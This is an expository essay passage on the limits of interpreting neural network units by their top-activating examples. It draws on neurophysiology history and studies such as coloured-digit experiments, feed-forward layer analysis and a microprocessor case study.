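People who name a unit after its top examples assume that its strongest activations show what it means. Physiologists had two reasons to assume this about neurons. A strong response stands out from chance variation, and Barlow interpreted it as certainty that a feature is present. The first reason doesn't apply to a neural network, because an activation of 0.1 is as exact as an activation of 10.

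Barlow's reason survives in one place, the softmax output of a classifier. If a is the total for a class, the probabilities of any two classes i and j have the ratio

pᵢ / pⱼ = exp(aᵢ − aⱼ).

A class's probability depends on the difference between its total and those of the other classes, so the highest total for a class need not mean the greatest certainty. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image built to maximize the output for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to activate the output for "impala" strongly as well. Suppose one photograph gives hartebeest 12 and impala 13, and another gives them 9 and 2. A ranking by hartebeest total puts the first photograph on top, but if these are the only plausible classes, the probability of a hartebeest is 27% for the first and 99.9% for the second. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing the softmax value or its logarithm,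 which favours images that activate one unit and not its neighbours. Units in earlier layers usually have no such link to probabilities, so researchers can't assume that their activations measure certainty.

Erhan and colleagues gave their own justification, which was that each unit seemed to have a single peak. When this did not hold for larger images, they wrote that it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple representation of a higher-layer unit for such images.

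The inputs in a dataset that activate a unit most strongly are also informative only if the dataset contains what the unit responds to. Physiologists such as Gross and colleagues knew their stimulus sets were inadequate, but they could at least change them during a recording.

Researchers can search the examples a network learned from, whereas a physiologist cannot replay everything a monkey has ever seen. Geva and colleagues searched the training text because they reasoned that whatever a unit has stored must come from the training examples. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues supports searching the training data. They ran the same mix of object and scene pictures through two networks, one trained on objects and the other on scenes, and took the 100 pictures with the largest average activation in a late layer of each. For the object-trained network, 78% of these pictures came from the object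 collection, compared with 24% for the scene-trained network. The later layers thus respond most strongly to the kind of picture the network learned from.

Training data can still mislead, because properties that usually occur together in it will also occur together in the top-activating examples. Researchers who use another dataset may find an entirely different pattern, as the ranked sentences from BERT showed.

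### The unit and its label

Physiologists studied single cells partly because an electrode picked up one cell at a time. A cell is also a physical object with one output fibre, so it was a natural thing to study even for people who doubted Barlow's first dogma. Neither reason applies to a neural network, where a researcher can record a whole layer and rank inputs along any direction in its activation space.

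The assumption that a single unit is the right object to interpret has some support in networks. Rectifiers act on each unit separately, and rotating a layer's axes made its units match fewer concepts. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues presented it as a perhaps counter-intuitive finding that people could interpret single units at all. Sparse autoencoders replace the neuron with a learned direction, but viewers still rank inputs for one feature at a time, which raises the question of whether a single feature is the right object to interpret.

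A further assumption is that the property people notice in the examples is the one the unit uses. This was reasonable for monkeys, because their visual systems are similar to those of people. Even so, vision scientists argued about whether the hand cell detected hands or stripes. A network shares none of this anatomy, and its answer can change after an alteration that people can hardly see.

Zhou and colleagues explain why names are a risky guide to which parts matter for recognition. People would list the eyes, nose and mouth as the parts of a face, which all have functions and names, but the parts that matter for recognizing a face may be different ones that have no name.

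Sarkar and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits in which every digit had its own colour. People would have given neurons 2 and 34 the same label, because the top images for both were pink fives. The researchers then exchanged the colours among the digits and ranked the new images. Neuron 2 still responded most strongly to the shape of a five, but neuron 34 now responded most strongly to the digit that had become pink. The highest activations on the new images were 71.3% of the original maximum for neuron 2 and 83.5% for neuron 34, so both neurons still responded fairly strongly.

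Looking at more pink fives could not have distinguished the two neurons, because shape and colour always occurred together in the training images. The researchers could distinguish them because they had added the colours themselves. In ordinary photographs or web text, somebody has to suspect that two properties occur together before testing them separately.

### Outputs and changes to the input

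Ranked inputs don't show what the rest of the system does with a unit's output. Physiologists had little choice but to accept this omission, since they could rarely find out where a cell's signals went. In a neural network the outgoing weights are available, and researchers have used them since Sejnowski and Lehky examined projective fields. Researchers can also measure a unit's effects directly, as Paulo and colleagues did.

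Outgoing weights need interpretation too. Geva and colleagues compared the token that a feed-forward layer ranks highest with the prediction from earlier layers. The earlier prediction usually stayed the same, even though the layer ranked a different token highest. When the prediction did change, it rarely became the layer's top token and more often became a compromise that neither had ranked first. The researchers suggest that a layer may sometimes work by vetoing a candidate, in which case the token it promotes most is a poor description of its role.

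An experiment on a computer chip suggests that complete access to a system does not guarantee understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulated processor running old video games. Engineers had designed the processor and its workings were already understood, so they could judge what each method revealed. They analysed the chip's connections, removed single transistors, looked for statistical relations among transistors, and plotted each transistor's activity against screen brightness to produce a tuning curve.

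Removing some transistors stopped every game, removing others stopped only one, and removing the rest made no difference. But a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs isn't really specific to *Donkey Kong*, since it performs an elementary operation that the other games happen not to require. Some tuning curves were also easy to read, but they did not explain how the chip worked.

To see how such a curve can arise, suppose a transistor switches whenever the processor adds two numbers, and a game does more addition while it draws bright scenery. The transistor will seem tuned to brightness, and a ranking of moments in the game by its activity will begin with bright screens. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information, and that more data might not help.

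Jonas and Kording's study of a chip is a limited warning for research on networks. Designers made the chip's transistors as general-purpose switches, while training can make a network's units specialize. The bed and waterfall units predicted which scenes a network would misclassify without them, and nothing in the chip matched the content of a game as closely. Jonas and Kording's conclusion also concerns naive use of their methods, which network researchers can combine with experiments on the input.

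The assumption that experiments varying the stimulus can be skipped has the least support from neuroscience. For Lettvin and colleagues, varying everything else about the stimulus was half of the method, and Tanaka's group spent most of its effort on such variations. Both groups worked with noisy cells that might die at any moment. In a network, testing each variation takes one exact calculation. The toolbox by Yosinski and colleagues shows activations live while a user moves things in front of a webcam, which is close to how physiologists explored a cell by hand.

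For one of Geva and colleagues' units, 21 of the 25 top prefixes end with "press". In some, players press a button, and in others somebody talks to the press. The annotator described the main pattern as the word itself. But many of the prefixes also concern games, sport or the media, including three of the four that do not end with "press", which are about a quarterback, a video game and news about a game. A researcher could try "olive press" and "trouser press" to see whether the word is enough to activate the unit, then replace "press" in the sentences about games to see whether the topic is enough.

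People probably skip this step because there are so many units. Ten minutes of such tests for each neuron in GPT-2 XL would take 51,200 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. Ranking takes almost no human time until someone reads the list, and a language model can now read it instead. Automated experiments like MAIA's reduce the labour, but the program still has to find the right variation to test.

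### Searching for a cell's best and worst images

Neuroscientists have meanwhile changed how they search for stimuli that activate neurons, partly with tools from machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues describe making natural-looking images for artificial units with a generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. A program adjusts the code instead of the pixels, which keeps the image from turning into noise.

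In 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues, whose method Dey and colleagues cite, used a generator to evolve images for individual nerve cells in monkeys. In outline, the search works like this:

1. Generate pictures from a set of different codes.
2. Show the pictures to the animal and record how strongly the cell fires for each.
3. Keep the codes of the most effective pictures, recombine them and change them slightly.
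4. Generate new pictures from the new codes and repeat.

For an artificial unit, a program can calculate how each number in the image generator's input code affects the activation. Nobody can do this for a nerve cell, so the search has to try images and select those that produce stronger responses. An experimenter no longer has to think of showing a hand or a toilet brush, so the choice of stimuli is less of a limit. But the generator can draw only certain kinds of picture, the search still looks for the strongest response, and a person still has to decide what the resulting picture shows.

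In studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers also looked for the stimuli that excite a cell least. Two decades earlier, Berkes and Wiskott had calculated both the most excitatory and the most inhibitory stimulus for model cells. The least exciting stimuli matter for any cell that fires at rest, especially one that responds only by firing less. They may also differ between cells that share a best image.

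A program that stores an artificial unit's 20 highest activations can store its 20 lowest in the same pass with almost no extra computation, provided it records them before a rectifier turns the negative values into zeros.
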